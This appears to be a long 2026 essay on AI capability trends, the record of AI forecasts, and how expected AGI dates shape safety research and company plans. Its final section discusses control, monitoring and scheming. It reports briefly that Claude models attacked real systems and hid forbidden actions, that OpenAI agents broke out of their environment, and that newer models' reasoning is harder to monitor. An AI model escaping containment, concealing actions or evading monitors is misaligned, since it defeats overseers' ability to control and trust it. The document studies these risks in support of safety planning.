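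*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. If errors are independent, four answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time, which would account for most of the drop.

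The same arithmetic gives much lower success rates on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a hundred steps without an error about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would do so about 90% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore suddenly make a useless agent useful, which is how Wiblin explains the change programmers noticed in December 2025. Agents can also finish a job despite making many errors if they notice and correct them, which the critic in the Remote Labor Index is meant to ensure.

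Models look less reliable on the exam than they usually are, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models longer to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Weak visual perception could hold AI back in design and architecture for longer than in accounting.

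### Abilities that models may lack

Sceptics often name abilities that present methods may never produce, such as learning on the job. A new employee improves a lot in the first few months, whereas a model soon reaches a plateau, because using it does not normally change its weights. It can keep notes, but these are a poor substitute for practice. In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and several of his guests argued that AI would not do significant jobs without this ability or some other major advance. Within two months programmers were handing agents whole projects, even though Wiblin could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles.

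AI can evidently do valuable work that lasts hours or days without learning on the job. It may still need that ability to replace someone who has spent years with the same clients. The recent gains on the Remote Labor Index don't settle this, because agents start each project afresh and aren't tested on whether they improve over months of work.

Recent results count more heavily against the claim that models cannot learn from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into games it has never played and scores how efficiently it works out the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a score of 30.2% for Opus 5 in the summer, when the next-best model scored 7.8%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. MindStudio points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The team behind the test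 called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

Astra's result refutes the broad claim that models cannot learn new rules quickly, but a game reacts when the player gets something wrong. The result doesn't show that models can pick up a standard that nobody has written down or scored. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

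The remaining candidate is original insight. In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but this did not much sway Wiblin, because the model had worked methodically through known approaches until one succeeded. He wanted to see a sudden new way of looking at a problem, though he admitted that human mathematicians rarely work that way either. Since then AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. After these results, it is no longer reasonable to claim that models only rearrange what people already know.

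These results are still little evidence that models have the research taste to choose which questions are worth years of work, because people had already posed the problems and knew what a solution would look like.

Some new evidence also suggests that skills can transfer between domains. Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks for which Anthropic never explicitly trained it, and in a simulation of a two-armed robot it outperformed most AI systems built for the purpose. People hoped for this kind of result in 2025 but didn't get it. But moving an object to the right place gives quick, clear feedback, so coding skill may transfer to robotics more easily than to choosing a business strategy.

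### The argument that adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument for slow change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that even with better models, there are limits to how fast people can build useful products and reorganise work around them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to be careful, laws require somebody to be accountable, and companies take years to reorganise. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

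Much of this is compatible with an early date for AGI, but they also argue that slow adoption holds back AI capabilities. Developers find out what goes wrong in a job by having AI do it, and where mistakes are dangerous, they can expand its use only gradually. This is why self-driving cars took many years to get from impressive demonstrations to ordinary streets. If other work resembles driving, developers will get training data for open-ended jobs only as fast as employers let AI do them.

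One reply is that adoption is already very fast. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 700% in the six months before July, according to Wiblin, and the price of renting a 2022 chip rose by half after agents took off in December. These figures are strong evidence that AI is useful, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who identify the reorganisation of work as the slowest stage, because a company can buy a lot of AI without reorganising its work.

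Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for the modest economic effects so far, which is that AI's work isn't good enough yet. Once it is, adoption may be quick. When Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, Epoch dropped that task from its test and partly automated it in its daily work. But Epoch is a small research group with no regulator and a professional interest in AI, so it can adopt AI more easily than almost any other organization, and a hospital, for example, would take longer.

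Freelance work has few such barriers, so it should change early. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. So far this looks more like people reorganising their work around a new tool than wholesale replacement, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account quite well. But the data cannot reflect the effect of Fable 5.2, which completes two in five projects and came out the day before the study.

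Their argument is weakest for AI research, which faces few of these obstacles. Someone could accept that hospitals and law firms will take decades to adopt AI and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### How to tell whether the gap is closing

Wiblin said in July that nobody could tell whether AI was improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, because no common scale covers both. The invented curve used earlier to illustrate METR's method now allows a rough comparison. On that curve, raising the success rate on a fixed set of tasks from 2.5% to 41.3% requires a time horizon about 47 times as long. Over thirteen months, the horizon would have to double every 2.3 months. METR's own horizon, measured on cleaner tasks, doubles every 3.6 months, so by this estimate the gap between clean and messy tasks is closing.

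The estimate could easily be wrong, because the curve's slope is invented and part of the gain came from better scaffolding and larger budgets. The Center for AI Safety also found that the time a freelance project takes a person does not predict how hard it is for AI, so a time horizon may be the wrong way to measure this work. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest a widening gap, but the index is the better guide to change over time because it uses the same freelance projects for each model.

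Better evidence would come from testing successive models on two fixed sets of tasks, one checkable and one open-ended, with the same budgets and scaffolds. People would grade the open-ended set. Epoch's tests of models on its own work could supply part of this evidence if Epoch keeps the tasks and the grading standard unchanged. A company could measure transfer directly by giving one of two copies of a model much more training on code and mathematics, then comparing both copies on jobs that neither had practised. Only the AI companies can afford to run this experiment at full scale.

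Among tests of whole jobs, Wiblin would be most impressed if Andon Labs' shops began to make a profit against human competitors. One profitable café could be luck. A fairer trial would be to open a dozen similar shops with equal funds, put AI in charge of half and experienced managers in charge of the rest, and compare their accounts after a year. The managers would learn from the first few months, so the trial would also show whether AI can compete without learning on the job. However, companies will probably have released several better models by the time the year is over.

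## How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what had happened. He found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts less so. The main exception was company leaders, who had been too optimistic, though in his view only slightly.

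### Eighteen months of forecasts

Many of the forecasts Todd checked come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
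| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected AI to reach 97% on it in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 94% more than three years before 2030.

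He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects only another two-point gain from 10% will forecast far too low.

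Todd thinks he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. People underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue more than its effect on the wider economy.

### The largest miss

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

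The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smoothly moving fluid could develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an unreleased model's proof that it can, along with a computer-checked version. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI ran the model on all six remaining prize problems, using up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours. OpenAI's Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

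It is debatable whether this is quite the event the researchers had in mind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the proof covers the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people mean the versions without one. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled". Quanta Magazine's first report, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), also mentions a dispute over credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year working on closely related problems with the help of AI, and Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

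Neither objection can account for the forecast being off by 28 years. Both are quibbles about a single problem, and Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Later forecasts were better but still far too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, including writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal.

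A few people did predict it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke because he had only two data points, and now considers his date conservative. One lucky extrapolation from two points is no reason to trust the method, but the experts' judgment of what was absurd proved even less reliable.

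### Older contests

A single miss on an event given a 4% chance would not prove much, but forecasters had made the same mistake before. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and about nearer events that would help test their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

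The superforecasters' errors on the four results are better counted as one big mistake than as four, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was bound to be wrong on all of them. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

The statistician Jacob Steinhardt also found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress in forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023, as Sarma and colleagues describe. The superforecasters underestimated it by more. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

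Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament. Experts did better on AI but worse on some other technologies. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate. If so, the experts' better record on AI benchmarks is a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about AGI.

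Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors such an algorithm, but Todd's experience with FrontierMath supports the same conclusion. Forecasters need a good reason to doubt that a trend will continue over the next year or two.

### Where forecasters were close

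Epoch AI gives a more flattering picture in its review of a survey in which 421 people forecast the events of 2025. (OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores.)

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
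| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but those for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Cotra, who came third in the survey, was too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

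But the organisers recruited these forecasters mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost any other group, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. Less optimistic groups would have forecast too little progress, which is what Todd found.

Even the forecasters most enthusiastic about AI underestimated its 2025 revenue by almost half, though they got test results roughly right. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the revenue error. From a corrected start of $6.4 billion, revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple. This runs against the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints customers.

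In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed researchers' forecasts for the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, and judged them "just right" overall. The large underestimates came later, in the years of rapid progress in language models.

### What company leaders got wrong

Leaders fare much worse when their predictions are judged on whether they came true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent AI predictions and had settled five by August. The only correct one was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four failures were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and a much older one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists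 obsolete.

Five cases are a very small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are probably bolder than average. The annual State of AI Report, which makes predictions for the coming year and later grades them itself, counts 33 of 69 as fully correct. A success rate depends as much on how bold the predictions were as on the forecaster's skill.

It also counts a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. Altman's prediction was months late at most, since programmers were handing whole projects to agents by the winter of 2025–26. Musk's has still not come true, and he has since postponed it.

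Amodei's case is harder to judge. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in "3 to 6 months", according to jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* reports that in October 2025 he said this had come true at Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, a much narrower claim than his original one about programming in general. In January 2026 he predicted that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work in six to 12 months.

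Todd suggests that anyone who had assumed that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". This correction extends the deadline for Amodei's original claim to September 2026. Anthropic's cautious count of its own code had passed 80% by May 2026, and the rest of the industry was presumably behind, so it seems doubtful that AI will be writing 90% of all code by September. For the boldest claims, even the corrected timeline may be too optimistic. A one-year delay also means that something forecast to take six months takes three times as long.

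### Grading whole scenarios

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its creators to measure the pace of real events against the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for example, 12 months of its events would take 16 months. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind, having risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%.

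AI's contribution to research scored lowest, at 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo explained in the comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The contribution had grown about as fast as the group expected, but from a lower starting point.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase probably reflects faster progress, especially in revenue. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. But the group had also stopped counting some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades are not quite comparable. The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. In the scenario,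 the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but there is no sign of this.

The latest comparison is the most favourable to the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is now speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario predicted it would five months later. In February, the same kind of measure had looked far behind the scenario. The new result rests on METR's estimate for a single company, and Lifland's group published it quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

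In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Collier (2026) reviews with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo foresaw the excitement about chatbots in 2023, the revenue that came with it, and AI assistants arriving in 2026. He also foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them two years later than they came. He predicted that developers would turn from making models bigger to having them work for longer in organised groups, which is a fair description of today's agents.

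His mistakes were mostly about how agents would develop and what people would do with AI. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate worlds for different political groups, which basically did not happen.

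This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, but Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get the exact years right. People also reread the essay because so much of it came true, while the scenarios from 2021 that were wrong have been forgotten. He and his colleagues graded *AI 2027* themselves.

### Whether the corrections apply to AGI

Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. If developments that lab leaders expect in six months take six to 18 months, they take one to three times as long as predicted. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's forecast gives a range of two to nine years.

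Todd's correction can also be read as a delay of up to 12 months, however far away the event is. The two readings give the same result for a six-month forecast but differ by five years for AGI. Amodei's longer forecasts suggest a third possibility. Over 18 months, his date for powerful AI moved six months later, so the remaining wait shrank by only one year.

| Correction | Time from October 2026 | Dates |
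|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| A delay of up to a year | 2 to 4 years | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
| Half as long again, as with Amodei | 3 to 4.5 years | Late 2029 to spring 2031 |
| Up to three times as long | 2 to 9 years | Late 2028 to late 2035 |

Even the latest of these dates is well over a decade before the LEAP experts' 2050, so ordinary over-optimism cannot explain the whole disagreement. Any of these corrections may also be wrong for Hassabis, because his dates have been moving earlier, unlike Amodei's and Musk's. If his new range is right, his old estimate of five to ten years was too cautious.

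Anyone who corrects the leaders' forecasts for optimism should also correct the panel's for pessimism. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would take more than five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, and it got close in 13 months, roughly a fifth of that time. If AGI also took a fifth of the time the panel expects, it would arrive in about 2031, but that date isn't credible, because mathematics has been one of AI's strongest subjects and AGI as the panel defines it must master every office job. The corrections to the leaders' forecasts have the same weakness, because they are based largely on predictions about code, agents and other things that AI was already beginning to do.

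Accuracy on short-term questions seems to be a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts are right. The best evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, too, people with short and long AGI timelines were about equally accurate in predicting the next year's benchmark scores.

The early part of *AI 2027* is a weak test of the full scenario for the same reason. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and a second in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The first story can come true without the second. The newsletter's author had made a related point that people who expect an explosion in AI progress make much the same predictions, until strong AGI arrives, as those who expect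 something slower and messier. Lifland disagreed and expects evidence for one view or the other before then, though he thinks it will take some care to interpret. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research is evidence of this kind, so it is more informative about AGI than another year of accurate revenue forecasts.

Better forecasters may not make forecasts of transformative AI more accurate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary. A model with an excellent record on elections could be no better than anyone else at predicting when an unprecedented event will happen.

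The forecasts have yet to be tested directly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of a well-known 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, leaves open the essay's central prediction that models will be doing the work of AI researchers by 2027. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If Hassabis's range is right, AGI will arrive before that question closes.

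## How expected dates shape AI companies' safety plans

Some safety projects take longer than Hassabis expects AGI to take, so safety researchers have to plan before they know whose forecast is right. They have to decide which research to begin now, which safeguards a company needs before it trains its next models, and how much of the work they can leave for AI to do later.

### Which research can finish in time

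Suppose that in December 2026 a research group can take on only one of two projects. An 18-month project would yield one unit of value and a five-year project would yield two, but either would be worth nothing if AGI arrived before it finished. The expected value of each project is its value multiplied by the chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

| Invented forecast | Chance AGI comes after mid-2028 | Chance AGI comes after 2031 | Expected value of 18-month project | Expected value of five-year project |
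|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 80% | 35% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Longer timeline | 90% | 60% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| AGI very soon or much later | 60% | 35% | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The short timeline narrowly favours the 18-month project, and the longer timeline clearly favours the five-year one. The last row also favours the five-year project, even though AGI is twice as likely to arrive by mid-2028 in that row as in the short timeline.

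This happens because AGI before mid-2028 would ruin both projects, so that possibility shouldn't affect the choice between them. If AGI has not arrived by then, the five-year project is the better choice if there is more than a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive before the end of 2031. That chance is 44% in the short timeline and 58% in the last row. Someone who thinks companies will either reach AGI very soon or face a chip shortage around 2030 may therefore have good reason to start slow research today.

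A whole field can divide its researchers between the two projects. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the value of each project grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so each additional person adds less than the one before. The best division is then 57 on the short project and 43 on the long one under the short timeline, or 36 and 64 under the longer timeline. The change of forecast reverses the right choice for a single group, but it moves only about a fifth of the field.

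The example understates the value of slow research, because real projects often produce something useful before they finish. It also assumes the work will take five years, although AI may soon do much of it faster.

### An early date or a broad range

Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines* has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with 80% of the probability between three and 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so he used to think it was too late to write another. But he gives only a one in five chance that transformative AI will come within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. Founding a research field, training students and doing foundational research are similarly slow. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

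Ord also wants people to hedge by preparing for early AI somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. He thinks governments and universities do far too little of this. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may focus too heavily on an early date, though he admits he can't see all their work.

In a reply to *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one reader accepts the wide range of possible arrival dates but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The same reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI comes early. For example, a monitor that catches a misbehaving agent in 2028 should still be useful in 2035, but a doctoral programme whose first graduates finish in 2032 can't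 help if transformative AI arrives in 2028.

This is a good argument for building safeguards early, but not for everything people do when they expect an early date. Ord points out that the world of 2035 could have different leading AI companies and a different balance of power between countries. People who expect the race to end in 2028 may make compromises to please whoever runs the companies and governments of 2026. They may also make public claims that discredit them if nothing dramatic happens by 2030. The harm from either would appear only if transformative AI took longer to arrive.

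Part of the disagreement is about probabilities. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before a five-year project is finished, the project has to be 1.25 times as valuable as one that produces results immediately. At 50%, it has to be twice as valuable, and at the 65% in the short timeline above, nearly three times. Ord observes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects are worth choosing even at 65%. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He wrote this in March 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, so that fraction should be lower for readers who have since moved to earlier dates.

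Ord also concedes that an extra year of AI safety work now may achieve more than the same year in the 2030s, because few people work on safety today and many more probably will later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

The right date for a company to have its safeguards ready is the earliest plausible arrival of a dangerous model, while Ord's broad range suits the research field as a whole, including researchers choosing careers. A company that prepares for a dangerous model in 2028 will have wasted some money and perhaps annoyed some customers if the model doesn't come until 2033. But if it prepares for 2033 and the model comes in 2028, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Axios quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and anyone who believes a figure even close to that should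 accept a lot of wasted effort from preparing early.

### Interpretability teams change course

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour, is the clearest case of researchers moving to work that produces results sooner. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hoped that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He expected a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, which would be at least three years before he expected that method to be ready.

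Google DeepMind's team changed course first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that over the previous year the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems "on the critical path to AGI going well". They now choose problems where their skills give them an advantage and test their progress experimentally.

Anthropic's team announced a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on breaking networks into parts people could understand, with the aim of eventually explaining the networks completely. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. For example, it builds monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model writes.

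An expected date only partly explains either move. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about existing problems, so a team could make the same choice even if it expected AGI in 2045. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Claude has also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Explaining a network completely has also proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are working better than expected.

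But the choice has a drawback if AGI comes late. Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have now moved away from the same long project, and researchers elsewhere have less access to the most capable models. Anthropic's team still does some basic science, including work on how models generalise from their training. Even so, by the mid-2030s there may be good tools for catching particular kinds of misbehaviour but no general explanation of why models misbehave. Lindsey does not consider the new monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so the quicker research does not yet provide what the slower research was meant to provide.

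A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that a generation of AI safety researchers has become used to looking for small improvements, and that large parts of the field "are not even aspiring" to do work that could solve misalignment. The reader clarified in an edit that Nanda's team is not the main target. If the reader is right, planning for an early date can do harm even when the date is correct, because a hundred modest improvements completed by 2028 may still not solve misalignment.

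### Plans written for AGI by about 2030

Google DeepMind published a paper on its technical approach to AGI safety in April 2025. The company's researchers were very unsure when AGI would arrive but considered 2030 plausible, so they prioritized safeguards that companies could quickly add to the way they already train and run models. Some of this work may be wasted if AGI turns out to need a very different design.

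The approach has two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Developers first try to train the model well, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge answers they could not judge alone. They then restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does, in case the training has failed. This second line is useful when time is short because a company can build it without first understanding the model. Finally, developers combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

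Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, had called for more detailed planning that January in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and worried that no company had published a detailed plan for this. His own draft plan seeks less than a full solution to alignment. Its central requirement is that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly "isn't successfully scheming", meaning it isn't hiding its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

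He then sorts safety work by whether this requirement depends on it. His essential layer includes keeping models' reasoning readable and monitoring it, running evaluations, securing model weights, and using control, which means limiting what a model can do so that it cannot cause a disaster even if it tries to. He puts interpretability, research on oversight, transparency and a better safety culture in a second layer, which he calls important. He might have ranked this work differently if there were ten years to prepare.

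A commenter who broadly liked the plan objected that Hobbhahn made too many things essential. Taken literally, his wording implied that a company with readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely still meet disaster if it lacked other forms of control. That claim may have been too strong in January 2025, but the evidence since then supports having a backup. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so a plan that relied entirely on readable reasoning would now be at serious risk of failing.

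Another commenter pointed to a gap in a RAND report that companies use to grade their security. The report discusses at length how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, but the commenter found nothing in it about a model attacking from the inside. About a year and a half later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their intended environment. Other readers of Hobbhahn's post objected that he left out governments.

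A safeguard also has to be cheap for companies in a race to use it. Some companies speed up a large model by having a small one draft the text, which the large one then checks. One reader suggested training the small model to flag signs of scheming as it drafts. Because the small model is already running, this monitoring would add almost no cost.

### Leaving the research to AI

Hobbhahn's central requirement makes sense only if AI then does much of the remaining safety work. The companies are counting on this too. 80,000 Hours lists a podcast episode in which Cotra discusses whether it is crazy that every AI company's safety plan is to "use AI to make AI safe". In *Built to benefit everyone*, their plan for OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki intend the company's automated researcher to work on alignment as well as on better models.

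The argument for leaving some safety research to AI is strongest when timelines are short. If AI can soon do research, safety teams will get far more labour than they could hire. It would then be wasteful for people to spend 2027 on work a model could do in an afternoon in 2028. They should instead work on whatever has to be in place before they can trust the model's results.

How much AI can help with safety research depends on how long it is good enough to do most of the work while people can still supervise it. Suppose this period lasts six months. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, researchers get five years of work done in that time. But if people have to do a fifth of the work, mostly checking, and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research is only 3.6 times as fast overall, and they get 21 months of work done. If people have to do half, they get 11 months of work done.

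A short takeoff therefore hurts this plan by shortening the useful period and leaving less time to discover that an apparently good result was wrong. With a two-year period and a fifth of the work left to people, the same calculation gives about seven years of research. This is one reason the length of the takeoff matters as much for safety as the date of AGI.

Current models are also least reassuring when it comes to checking research. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment could work towards a reliable score, but much of alignment research has no such score. A researcher may have to decide whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest, and a model with hidden aims would have a reason to give the wrong answer. AI is therefore poorly suited to working out how its own research should be checked, and people should start that work early, regardless of when they expect transformative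 AI.

Safety teams also need computing power. Once agents can do both safety and capabilities research, a company could assign nearly all of them to work on its next model. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal for March 2028 without speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research.

### Why capability thresholds still need forecasts

The companies' formal safety policies mostly use capability thresholds instead of dates. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. A threshold applies whether a model reaches it in 2027 or 2040, so people who disagree about timelines can support the same policy.

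The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. At the High level, the company must have safeguards before it releases a model, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. One test of the Critical level for self-improvement is whether AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes the acceleration threshold that Cotra thinks the company has already crossed.

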